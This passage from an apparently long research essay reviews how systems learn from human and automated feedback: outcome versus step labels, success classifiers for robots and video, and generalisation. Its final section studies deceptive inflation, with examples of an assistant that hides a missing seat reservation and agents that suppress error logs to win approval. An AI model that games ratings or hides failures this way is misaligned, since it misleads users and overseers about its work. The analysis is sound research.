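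Du and colleagues ran simulations with 100 steps, varying the number of segments from 1 to 100. Regret fell rapidly with more segments, as the theory predicts.

By contrast, they found that when the person reports a number for each segment, the sum of its rewards plus some noise, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on m, apart from logarithmic factors. Five reports give more data than one, but each covers only a fifth of the attempt, and these effects cancel out for estimating the total. A sum also has no flat region, so 9 and 10 are as easy to distinguish as 1 and 2. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for learning from recorded attempts. It shows how to turn total rewards into estimated rewards for each step with little statistical loss, as long as the recorded attempts cover the situations that the new policy will encounter. The loss grows only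 as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

So one report per attempt isn't necessarily a problem, and much of the damage in Du and colleagues' model comes from reducing the report to a yes or a no. But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems in which a system that explores for itself learns far less efficiently from a numerical total for each attempt than from a reward at every step.

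The exponential factor also depends on the threshold, the total reward at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. Du and colleagues' model sets it at zero, however long the attempt. A user who expects more of a longer task might have a threshold of 10, and would then approve the better plan 50% of the time and the worse one 27%, so a single label would distinguish them well. A comparison has a similar advantage because it depends only on the difference between the two attempts. Under the same curve, a person shown both plans would pick the better one 73% of the time. Long tasks are harder to learn from single labels mainly because their totals vary more, so more attempts end up far from the threshold, where nearly everyone gives the same answer.

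*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends these results to problems with too many situations to list, provided that known features describe each one. It shows the same exponential factor for yes-or-no labels, with a lower bound that now fully matches it, and again shows that the number of segments hardly matters for sums. It also cites a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues for a system that receives the total reward but no record of its own steps. In the worst case, that system's regret grows exponentially with the length of the attempt, even though the feedback is a number.

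Liu and colleagues also allow the system to choose the segments after seeing each attempt. Equal lengths give the best guarantee because a segment's contribution to the bound grows exponentially with its length. With a maximum total of 10 and five segments, equal segments contribute 48 in all, while one segment of 6 and four of 1 contribute 426. The bound depends on the square root of this sum, so the uneven split makes that part of it three times as large. This compares only upper bounds, so a cleverer division might still help. The comparison also treats all segments as equally easy to judge, but people can probably judge "the choice of train" more reliably than "steps 21 to 40".

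### Labelling each step of a solution

Step labels have mostly been tested on mathematics, because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line of the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first full comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school problems and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a correct final answer, how often human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

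In the table, "final answers" means the model trained on its own solutions that reached the correct answer, and "written solutions" means it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model picked the answer.

| What the model learned from | How it picked an answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind correct answers |
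|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as models trained on written solutions, but their solutions contained far more bad reasoning. In one example, a model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It stated that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct total, so the solution would earn full reward if only the final answer were labelled.

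The table gives limited evidence about step labels, because only the last two rows differ purely in the kind of label, and the gap between them is small compared with the disagreement among raters. Between the first row and the fourth, faulty reasoning fell from 19.8% to 4.4%, and the written solutions and the reward model trained on final answers each account for about half of that fall. Uesato and colleagues also found that the reward model trained on final answers had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained a model on the solutions that such a reward model scored highest, instead of on those with correct final answers, its rate of faulty reasoning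 was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the model in the third row.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model based on GPT-4 on those labels, then used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, only slightly more often than a majority vote (61.3%).

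The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. They used the large step-trained model in place of human labellers and applied each kind of label to the same solutions. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. It also gave better results than training on the large model's verdicts on whole solutions. Those verdicts would already reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, so the advantage of step labels didn't come only from catching such answers.

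Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment. Their step labels stopped at the first mistake, so they gave the same information as a single yes for a correct solution, but also gave the position of the mistake for a wrong one. On a hard problem where 95% of solutions are wrong, a single no gives only 0.07 bits. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its position adds 3.3 bits. A single no can also reject many correct steps. Labellers mostly saw convincing wrong solutions, and only 14% of the solutions reached the correct answer, yet 73% of the steps they labelled were correct.

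The extra information need not take much extra effort to collect, since someone who reads a solution closely enough to reject it has usually found the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, judging a solution and finding its first mistake are the same task. The traveller, however, reads only a short confirmation and never sees the search, so labelling the steps of a booking would take much longer than pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

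Later work has tried to get step judgements with fewer human labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model to check solutions, with rewards based only on whether the whole solution was correct. When the model reasoned in words before giving its verdict, its score for finding faulty steps rose by 13.9 points from 63.8 (out of 100). When it output only the labels, the score rose by 0.7 points from 47.5. Outcome labels could therefore teach this model to check steps substantially better only when it wrote out reasoning that the training could improve.

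*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step labels with verdicts on whole solutions. Its model predicts at each step whether sound reasoning breaks down or faulty reasoning recovers, and carries these predictions forward to predict the final outcome. Training uses errors in the predicted outcome to correct the predictions for earlier steps, so the model can learn from a few solutions with step labels and many with only a verdict.

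*VeriGate* (2026) notes that a model trained to judge individual steps can be biased, and that a system in training can learn to exploit its mistakes, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to cheat. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding every step can also lead a model to write needlessly long reasoning.

### Why final answers were enough for large models

One argument against the value of step labels is that large models have improved a lot without them. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, training on final answers alone cut the error rate from 41.5% to 23.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later learned to reason from millions of attempts, mainly through rewards for correct final answers. Both models learned despite the difficulty of working out which steps deserved credit.

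Learning from a single verdict on many steps did take many attempts, which was practical because programs supplied the verdicts. A program rarely makes a mistake, and it can check dozens of attempts at the same problem, enough for the small average push toward each correct step to show through the noise. Users of a booking assistant make each request once, and most of them give no rating. If it takes about 100 labelled attempts at the ten-part booking to expose one recurring fault, a program could provide those labels in minutes, while an assistant whose users rate 0.6% of its work would need nearly 17,000 bookings.

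Mathematics also suits final-answer labels unusually well, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of label to agree less in other areas, where bad behaviour can earn good ratings. For example, a booking assistant could get a thumbs up by leaving an awkward change of trains out of its confirmation.

Credit assignment is harder still for systems that act over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, calls the problem a bottleneck for reasoning models and a more severe one for agents that browse the web or use tools. One difficulty is that single actions often aren't right or wrong in themselves. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that in such tasks, developers have to estimate an action's quality from what eventually happens. Choosing the 7.15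 train over the 7.40 is a mistake only if the 7.15 runs late or the user would have preferred to sleep. The paper uses programs to check that each step's output has the required form. Such a check would catch a missing date in the booking, but it wouldn't show which train the user would prefer.

For the train booking, a modest form of segment feedback may be most practical. The assistant could show the chosen train and ask for a yes or no before paying, then ask again after booking. A no to the first question would place the fault in the search or the choice of train before the assistant had spent any money.

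## Carrying the learned judgement to new instructions and observations

People can label only a small share of the tasks a system will meet, whether they label whole attempts or separate steps. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded pairs of people in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. One person typed a request, such as to lift a toy, and the other carried it out. The 610,608 episodes contained 320,144 differently worded requests, so about half the requests used wording nobody had typed before.

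A success classifier takes the instruction as an input, so it can score a new request without a new label. But its scores can be wrong for anything unlike its training data, so a developer who uses it as a reward needs to know on which new tasks its scores still match people's judgements.

### What can differ from the training data

The mildest change in an instruction is a new combination of familiar words. For example, a classifier might learn from thousands of labelled train bookings in which "before nine" appeared with "under 40 pounds", and "before noon" with "a reserved seat". If a user then asks for a reserved seat before nine, the classifier needs to have learned what each phrase contributes separately from the phrases that accompanied it.

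Longer or harder instructions require more of the classifier. If it checks each requirement correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it approves a correct booking with three requirements 94% of the time, but one with twenty requirements only 67%. Longer instructions also introduce relations that short ones never contain. For example, on a journey with two trains, the second has to leave after the first arrives, and labels on single-train bookings don't show whether that requirement is met.

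Observations can also become richer. A classifier that learned from a table with columns for fare, arrival time and seat number may receive a screenshot of the booking page instead. It then has to find those facts among logos and adverts, and it may rely on something irrelevant, such as a green banner that appeared on every successful booking in the training data.

### AGILE: learning the goal from examples

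*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of reuse in a small grid world. An agent picks up coloured blocks and drops them elsewhere to carry out instructions such as putting a red circle north of a blue square. The method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains two networks at the same time.

One network, the discriminator, is a success classifier that takes an instruction c and an image s of the grid and outputs D(c, s), the estimated probability that the grid satisfies the instruction. The other network is the agent's policy, which earns a reward of 1 at every step where D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

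The discriminator minimises cross-entropy, as success classifiers usually do, but its labels have an unusual source. The positive examples are instructions paired with finished grids from a fixed collection. The negative examples are grids that the policy produces during its attempts, all of which AGILE labels as failures without anyone checking them.

That assumption is nearly correct at first and becomes less so as the agent improves. Suppose half of the training examples are positive, and a share q of the agent's grids satisfy their instructions and look just like the ones in the collection. The discriminator then sees each kind of correct grid once as a success for every q times it sees it as a failure, so its best estimate for such a grid is

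D = 1 / (1 + q)

This is 0.91 when q is 0.1, well above the threshold of 0.5, but only 0.56 when q is 0.8, so a small error is then enough to leave a correct grid unrewarded. The agent's success thus makes the labels it learns from less accurate, and its performance falls.

To remedy this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the supposed failures by their score from the discriminator D and keep only a share ρ of them, discarding those with the highest scores because they are the most likely to be successes. Keeping too few would remove the near misses that D learns most from. Keeping 25% worked best. With larger shares, the agent learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

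With this remedy, the discriminator's accuracy and the agent's success rate on the 990 possible instructions both reached 99.5%. An agent trained with a hand-written reward and an additional prediction task reached 99.9%. Early in training, 20% to 50% of the discriminator's rewards were false positives, depending on ρ. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these false positives helped the agent start learning. With 8,000 examples, AGILE's agent succeeded 60% of the time, and it needed more than 100,000 to reach its best performance.

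Bahdanau and colleagues held out 99 of the 990 instructions and trained on the rest. The agent did as well on the unseen instructions as on those it had practised. But the instructions came from a simple grammar with five spatial relations, so the test mostly involved new combinations of familiar words. The networks were also well suited to such combinations, because they had one module for each word, connected according to the instruction's grammar. A version that processed each instruction as a plain sequence of words still reached a 97.5% success rate, though on the full set of instructions and not on the held-out ones.

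The test also measured the agent's success, not whether the discriminator would have judged the unseen instructions correctly. A second experiment tested more directly whether the discriminator could be reused. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, and the agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the agent further, with the old discriminator as its only source of reward and no new examples. Success rose to 69.3%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. The discriminator's rewards were still useful in a world that behaved differently, although the instructions had not changed.

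### Reading satisfaction from another agent's network

AGILE needs many examples, which is a problem when a person has to judge each one. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, tried to reduce the number of labels by starting from a network that had already learned something about people. An agent pursuing some other goal around people may have to predict how they will react. If its network represents their reactions, a few labels might be enough to extract that information.

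Wichers used a grid world in which an agent earns reward by pressing a button that collects apples. If it collects too many, a simulated human becomes angry and starts taking apples back. The agent can switch on an electric fence to scare the human away, but it loses reward for as long as the fence is on. To do well, the agent has to switch on the fence just before the human gets angry. Each state had a single yes-or-no satisfaction label, 0 if the human was angry or had been scared off and 1 otherwise.

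A small network then learned to predict the label from 50 examples. Wichers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen "satisfied" state above a randomly chosen "not satisfied" one, so guessing gives 0.5. Predictors that used the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's network reached 0.93, while those that used the image of the grid reached 0.80. Even a single unit of the agent's network gave 0.88.

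A control experiment supports the idea that the agent had learned about the human. In it, the agent lost nothing when the human took its apples, so it had no reason to anticipate anger, and the AUC from its network fell to 0.79. An agent may therefore represent a person's satisfaction well only to the extent that it affects the agent's own reward.

Wichers, Volpato and colleagues continued this work at AI Safety Camp 2020 and described it in *Extraction of human preferences*. They returned to the apple world, although their post describes the simulated human as the one who switches on the fence. The preference to predict was the number of apples at which the human would switch it on. They also built a second environment in the shooting game Doom, where the simulated human was a monster and the predictor had to tell whether it was attacking the agent or another character, an infected marine.

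The project compared several predictors, again with 50 labelled examples for training and 500 for validation. The baseline was an image network that learned from the environment alone. Another predictor added new layers on top of part of the trained agent's network. Others used a compressed version of the agent's internal activity or searched its network for a smaller one that could predict the label.

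In the apple world, adding layers to the agent's network gave better predictions than the baseline. In Doom, no method that used the agent beat the baseline, and the team stopped the research. The answer may already have been clear from the Doom image, or the agent may have been able to play well without tracking whom the monster was attacking. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

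*Extraction of human preferences* describes the label as binary without discussing what two values might leave out. Wichers had written that the approach could use other kinds of labels, and left more complex environments to future work. In the comments on the post, a reader suggested that some preferences are so simple that the environment alone reveals them, while others, such as how sublime a haiku is, would be too complex for even the agent to capture, so only preferences between these extremes would be worth extracting. Mislav Jurić, a member of the team, agreed and said the apple world was one of the easy cases. The team had also started work on the strategy game StarCraft, where training was expensive and unstable, but dropped it after the Doom results.

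Fifty yes-or-no labels supply at most 50 bits, which can be enough to find a threshold number of apples. Learning a preference with many parts would take more, and the agent's network would have to represent every part.

### Judging video

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* used a richer setting, with video from inside a simulated house and instructions in people's own words. In one episode, an agent was asked to put a white robot on the bed and did so. A reward model gave it high scores around the moments when it found the robot and put it down. When the researchers changed only the colour in the request, to one that matched no robot in the room, and ran the reward model again on the same recording, it gave little reward.

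Changing one word while keeping the recording fixed is an easy way to check whether a classifier uses that word. But this test covered a single episode, and the reward model had learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of agents, rather than satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

The same project also trained a classifier on people's yes-or-no labels. Since 93% of the labelled human episodes were successes, a classifier that always answered yes would have been right 93% of the time. The researchers therefore measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that the classifier recognises. Guessing scores 50% on this measure. They also trained the classifier to reject successful recordings paired with an instruction from a different episode. These pairs provide more negative examples without more labelling, and a classifier can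 recognise them only by comparing the instruction with the video.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 82% on new recordings of people but 62% on recordings of the project's best agent. Human raters averaged 90% across people and agents. The classifier had learned only from people, and an agent's mistakes can look different from a person's. Its predicted success rates still distinguished better agents from worse ones, because errors on single episodes matter less in an average. So a classifier may be good enough to compare two systems but unreliable as a reward for each attempt.

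In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked whether broad pretraining would make such classifiers more reliable. They took Flamingo, a model with three billion weights already trained on large amounts of text and images, and trained it further on short clips, each paired with a question such as whether the agent had placed the cactus left of the sofa. They compared it with classifiers that other researchers had designed for each setting, including one for the simulated house and six for a robot arm that inserts and removes gears. The robot figures below are averages over the six tasks.

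| Balanced accuracy on | Specialised classifier | Flamingo after further training |
|---|---|---|
| House: familiar tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| House: familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| House: new tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% |
| Robot: same camera | 98.3% | 89.7% |
| Robot: different camera | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Robot: extra objects in view | 87.6% | 88.8% |

In the house, the two methods were about equally accurate on familiar tasks. On the robot, the specialised classifiers were more accurate under their training conditions, although the same-camera test included all the training episodes, which inflates both methods' scores. When the camera moved, two of the six specialised robot classifiers fell to within four points of chance and another fell to 50.9%. Flamingo, the pretrained model, lost less than eight points on every task, so it handled changes in what the camera showed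 better than the specialised classifiers did.

Flamingo did much worse on new tasks, such as those using words absent from training, like "hit", or new shapes, like arranging objects in a square when training had covered arcs and triangles. It scored 59.3%, only a quarter of the way from guessing to the roughly 88% that human raters score on this kind of judgement. On first-person videos of everyday activities such as washing dishes, it scored 99% on the training clips but 62% on new videos.

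Du and colleagues also used the classifiers to choose which recordings a robot should imitate. The robot inserted the large gear in 30 of 100 attempts when Flamingo chose the recordings, and in 33 of 100 when the specialised classifier did. Flamingo was less accurate but nearly as useful here. However, the recordings came from human operators, and imitation gave the robot no way to search for attempts that would fool the classifier.

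### From easy tasks to hard ones

People can label easy tasks cheaply and accurately, so developers would like a classifier trained on those labels to work on hard tasks too. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. A good test would score three classifiers on the same hard tasks: one trained only on easy tasks, one trained on hard tasks, and one trained on neither. The difference between the last two shows how much training on hard tasks improves the score, and the first classifier's score shows how much of that improvement easy labels can provide.

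The experiments described here only approximate this design. Lightman and colleagues tested a reward model trained on mathematics on recent exams, where it beat a majority vote, but this was mainly a change of subject. AGILE's second task comes closer to a change of difficulty. Its agent had to arrange four blocks into a named shape, sometimes with four blocks of another colour in the way. People judged 92% of the results correct with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight. But training had covered both cases, and Bahdanau and colleagues report that the agent usually tried to make the right shape and got stuck among the other blocks, so the drop seems to be due more to the policy than to the judge.

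Recent robot benchmarks test the judge on its own. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collects 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources, with the sources' own success labels. It tests 13 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%.

The difficulty depended mainly on what a judge had to see. The strongest models were right 90% to 95% of the time on a set of household and tabletop tasks called RoboFAC. Accuracy was generally high where an object's movement showed whether the task had succeeded. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have made contact, no model scored above 60%. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones.

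When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Navasardyan and colleagues established this from the reasoning of only one model, Gemma-4-31B, but results on 30 deliberately staged failures suggest that other models share the tendency. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of the 30 as successes, a false-positive rate of 60%, and accepted 13 with different settings. GPT-4o accepted 14 and Gemma accepted 8. The detector RoboFAC-7B accepted none, but only because it called nearly everything a failure, and its average balanced accuracy was 51%.

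A classifier can score much higher when tested on familiar equipment. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 records of robot attempts and reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new attempts by one model of low-cost robot arm. The best score in FailBench on a different collection of attempts, largely with the same model of arm, was 78%. The recordings and judges both differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone.

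A classifier's approval is less trustworthy on harder tasks, even if its accuracy stays the same, because there are fewer successes to approve and more failures to approve by mistake. The table shows the share of approved attempts that succeeded, for a classifier that is equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Accuracy of the judge | System succeeds in 80% of attempts | System succeeds in 10% of attempts |
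|---|---|---|
| 77% | 93% | 27% |
| 95.2% | 99% | 69% |

With the weaker judge, nearly three in four approved attempts at the hard task are failures, so a system that learns only from approved attempts would learn mostly from failures. Because the judge's accuracy also tends to fall on harder tasks, the share of approved attempts that succeed could be even lower.

### Criteria that agree until the task grows

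A classifier that is right about every task in its training data can still be wrong about a more complex one, because the labels may fit several criteria equally well. Suppose a user wants to spend less than 40 pounds, and the training data contain only bookings of one ticket. The criteria "the total is under 40 pounds" and "each ticket is under 40 pounds" then give the same result for every booking. Later, the user asks for a return journey, and the assistant buys two tickets at 30 pounds each, for a total of 60 pounds. A classifier that has learned the criterion for each ticket approves this booking even though the user rejects it.

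Bayes' rule shows why more labels of the old kind don't help. Call the criteria A and B. After labels y₁ to yₙ,

odds of A against B = initial odds × [P(y₁ | A) / P(y₁ | B)] × … × [P(yₙ | A) / P(yₙ | B)]

A and B predict the same label with the same probability for a single ticket, so that label's factor is exactly 1. Even a million such labels would not change the odds. They make the classifier more accurate on single tickets and can make a developer more confident in it, but they provide no evidence about return journeys.

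A booking on which criteria A and B disagree provides such evidence immediately. If users press the wrong button 20% of the time, each label that matches A and contradicts B multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, so four such labels turn even odds into 256 to 1. But if the criteria disagree on only one booking in a thousand, a developer who labels bookings at random needs about 4,000 labels to get four useful ones. Ten independent ambiguities like this one, each with two possible readings, leave 1,024 criteria that all fit the training data.

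AGILE's spatial instructions were ambiguous in this way. A block "north of" another could be immediately above it or anywhere higher up, and Bahdanau and colleagues required the blocks to be adjacent. If the discriminator had compared correct grids only with grids that reversed the order of the blocks, either meaning would have fitted the examples. But its negative examples came from the agent's own attempts, so an agent that earned reward by leaving a gap between the blocks would have filled the training data with such grids, all marked as failures. Labelling the current policy's behaviour therefore tends to expose a wrong criterion that the policy exploits, at least on the tasks it is practising.

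Guardian, a failure detector tested in FailBench, may have learned the wrong criterion. Researchers often create failures by editing recordings of successes, for example by reversing the arm's movement. The failures in such data are exactly the edited recordings, and Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can score well by recognising traces of the editing. Guardian scored 85%, the best of all 13 models, on a set of edited recordings made by its own developers. It averaged 63% across all the sources and scored 50% on one set of ordinary failures. These scores would fit a detector that recognises editing, but they would also fit one that works well only with a particular robot and camera.

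Two common criteria for office and programming work are whether it does what the instruction says and whether it does what the task needs. They agree when the instruction is complete. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 coding sessions and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. In one of their examples, an online checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks for a feature that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so code that follows the instruction literally would charge those customers twice.

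Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that a system could discover by examining the project. The short opening instruction for each task covered at most two. Eight leading models met all five requirements 53 to 67 percentage points less often with this instruction than with a complete one. The gap remained when models could submit up to four times, with a simulated user describing a problem after each failed submission.

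These models did the work rather than judging it, but the same ambiguity would affect a success classifier trained on complete instructions. No one could tell from its labels whether people had checked the work against the wording of the instructions or against the need behind them.

The two criteria can also differ in what they refer to. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses a system that predicts what cameras will show after each action and chooses the action that leads to the most happy humans. It could choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. One proposed solution is to read out the system's internal understanding of the real situation. *Extraction of human preferences* attempted something similar with the apple-collecting agent. But if the real situation matches how things look on camera in every labelled case, a readout trained on those labels could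 equally well pick up how things look on camera.

### Does pretraining favour the intended criterion?

Pretraining changes the initial odds in Bayes' rule. The model has processed many texts in which people discuss the cost of a trip, and they usually mean the total. If pretraining makes "the total is under 40 pounds" a thousand times more probable than a limit on each ticket, the classifier will probably judge return journeys correctly even if it has no labels for them. The labels then only have to indicate which familiar concept the user has in mind, much as a few bits are enough to draw out a behaviour that a model can already produce.

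Some of the robot results support this argument. Du and colleagues' pretrained model did better than the specialised classifier on unseen tasks and from a new camera angle. In FailBench, every general-purpose model except the smallest scored higher than every detector built to recognise robot failures. Five of these detectors could be compared directly with the general models they were built from, and all five did worse. Training on a narrow set of labelled failures seems to have replaced some of the general models' broader understanding with something that worked only on that set.

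*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* adds evidence from agents that learned by imitation. The researchers removed every episode containing an orange duck but kept other orange objects and ducks of other colours. When asked to lift an orange duck, the agent did almost as well as one trained on all the data. Training on all the other instructions also helped an agent that saw only an eighth of the episodes about placing objects. It reached 60% of full performance on placing tasks with this extra training and 7% without it. The agent had not been pretrained on internet text, so broad training within one environment can also provide reusable concepts. However, the duck test involved only a new combination of familiar words, and it tested the agent's actions rather than a judge's verdicts.

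Other results show that pretraining does not guarantee accurate judgement. Before further training, Flamingo scored at chance on the everyday videos, and 52% after seeing four examples, though it was a small model from several years ago. The best model on FailBench was much stronger, but it still misjudged nearly one attempt in four and scored only slightly above chance on assembly. The benchmark's two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2025 and 2024, so newer and larger models might do better.

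A model can have the right criterion and still give a wrong verdict because the image doesn't show the evidence clearly. For example, a wide shot of the workspace may not show whether a peg is fully inserted. Navasardyan and colleagues tested this by having a model first mark the part of the image that would settle the outcome, then judge a cropped version. Gemini 3 Flash's average rose from 77.3% to 79.7%, with a gain of nearly 11 points on one set of simulated tasks. On assembly it gained only two points, and it caught two fewer of the 30 staged failures. Poor visibility therefore explains some of the errors, but not most.

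Chen designed RoboJev to keep the benefits of pretraining while learning from labels. Training leaves the part of the model that processes images unchanged and adjusts only a small set of added weights in the language part. For some of the data sources, a penalty also keeps RoboJev's predictions close to those of the original model. The 95.2% score on one type of robot arm doesn't show whether these methods preserve the general model's performance on unfamiliar robots.

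A developer can also ask people to label bookings on which plausible criteria disagree. For the fare, a label on one return journey is more useful than labels on a thousand single tickets. Someone has to think of the ambiguity first, but training several classifiers on the same labels can help, because a new task on which they disagree is a good candidate for a label. However, classifiers that all start from the same pretrained model may learn the same wrong criterion and agree on return journeys too.

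## When the person is satisfied but the work is not good

Suppose the assistant finds a train that costs 35 pounds and arrives at 8.40, but it can't reserve a seat because the railway's website returns an error. The confirmation lists the train, arrival time and fare but doesn't mention the seat, so the user assumes it is included and presses thumbs up. The label accurately records the user's satisfaction, but the booking fails one of the user's three requirements.

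Every label depends on what the person believes when giving it, and people often have less information than the system. Users who rate a ChatGPT answer, for example, usually haven't seen the web pages it drew on. People can also misread what they see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball.

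### When training rewards a belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what a system learns from a person in this position. After an observation o, the person gives each trajectory τ that might lie behind it a probability B(τ | o). If u(τ) is what a trajectory is really worth to the person, their judgement rests on

û(o) = Σ B(τ | o) × u(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories. Standard training treats û as if it were u, so it favours the policy with the highest average û.

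Suppose the assistant reserves a seat in 70% of bookings. A booking with a seat is worth 0.9 to the user, and one without is worth 0.2 if the user finds out on the train. If the assistant says in the confirmation that there is no seat, the user can make other plans, which raises the value to 0.4. That is still below the 0.5 needed for a thumbs up, so an assistant that always reports whether it reserved a seat gets a thumbs up on 70% of its bookings.

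Another assistant never mentions the seat. If users take its silence to mean a 90% chance of a seat, they value every booking at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 and always press thumbs up. Training on the labels therefore favours the silent assistant, although its bookings are worth 0.69 on average, compared with 0.75 for the honest assistant's.

Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind take two forms. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates a policy's attempts, and E⁻ the average amount by which the person underestimates them. Then

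average û = average u + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training settles on a policy that looks better to the person than the best policy does but is worth less. Its average û is higher than the best policy's and its average u is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. In the seat example, E⁺ is 0.19 for the silent assistant and zero for the honest one.

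Lang and colleagues call the other form overjustification, in which a system wastes effort proving it did good work. Suppose an assistant always reserves a seat, but its short confirmation leaves this out, and a distrustful user thinks there is only a 30% chance of a seat. The user values the booking at 0.41 and presses thumbs down. If the assistant can attach a complete log of its dealings with the railway, the user sees that the seat is reserved and presses thumbs up. But reading the log takes time, which lowers the booking's value from 0.9 to 0.7. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

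They also trained simulated agents to install software while a simulated person read the log. One agent could suppress error messages, and it learned to do so when the person rarely suspected that an empty log hid a failure. The other could turn on a long log that the person disliked reading, and it did so when the person was too ready to believe that an empty log meant a skipped installation. The levels of trust at which the agents changed their behaviour matched the theory in all but four cases.

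The theory assumes that a given trajectory always produces the same observation, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons from a person whose answers follow the logistic curve. So collecting more data wouldn't remove either failure, and neither would switching from labels to comparisons.

### Recovering the true value from a mistaken judgement

A developer who knew what the person believed could correct for those beliefs when interpreting the feedback. In the robot example, approval of a hand in front of a ball would count as approval of grasping, since the evaluator thought the robot had grasped the ball. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the software task. Ordinary training never led to the best action. Training that accounted for the person's beliefs did so in three of the four versions, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

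The correction can fail because some outcomes look identical to the person. If users only ever see a confirmation that doesn't mention the seat, their judgements give only an average over bookings with and without one. An average of 0.83 fits a user who rates bookings 0.9 with a seat and 0.2 without, but it also fits a user who rates them 0.82 with a seat and 0.92 without. An assistant that settled on the second pair would try to avoid reserving seats.

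Lang and Forré describe when this ambiguity disappears. They consider it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire trajectories, and assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether there is a seat. Each feature is weighted by how much the person cares about it. The true value of a trajectory is the weighted sum of the features it actually has, and the person's judgement is the same sum over the features they believe it has.

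For example, suppose a user gives a seat a weight of 0.4 and arrival before nine a weight of 0.5. The user always thinks a seat is 90% likely, so they value a punctual booking at 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.86 and a late one at 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A developer who knows about the 90% estimate can subtract 0.36 from 0.86 to get the weight for punctuality, 0.5, and divide 0.36 by 0.9 to get the weight for the seat, 0.4. A punctual booking with no seat is therefore worth 0.5, not 0.86, even though the user never found out that there was no seat.

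Now suppose the user believes that late trains never have reserved seats. The user then expects a late booking to have neither feature and values it at zero, so the developer can infer the weights only from the 0.86. Weights of 0.4 on the seat and 0.5 on punctuality would produce it, but so would weights of 0.9 and 0.05. A punctual booking with no seat is worth 0.5 under the first pair and 0.05 under the second.

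We can recover the true values if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person believed in after some observation. Subtracting the first user's belief about late bookings from their belief about punctual ones gives "punctual, no seat", but no weighted sum of the second user's beliefs does.

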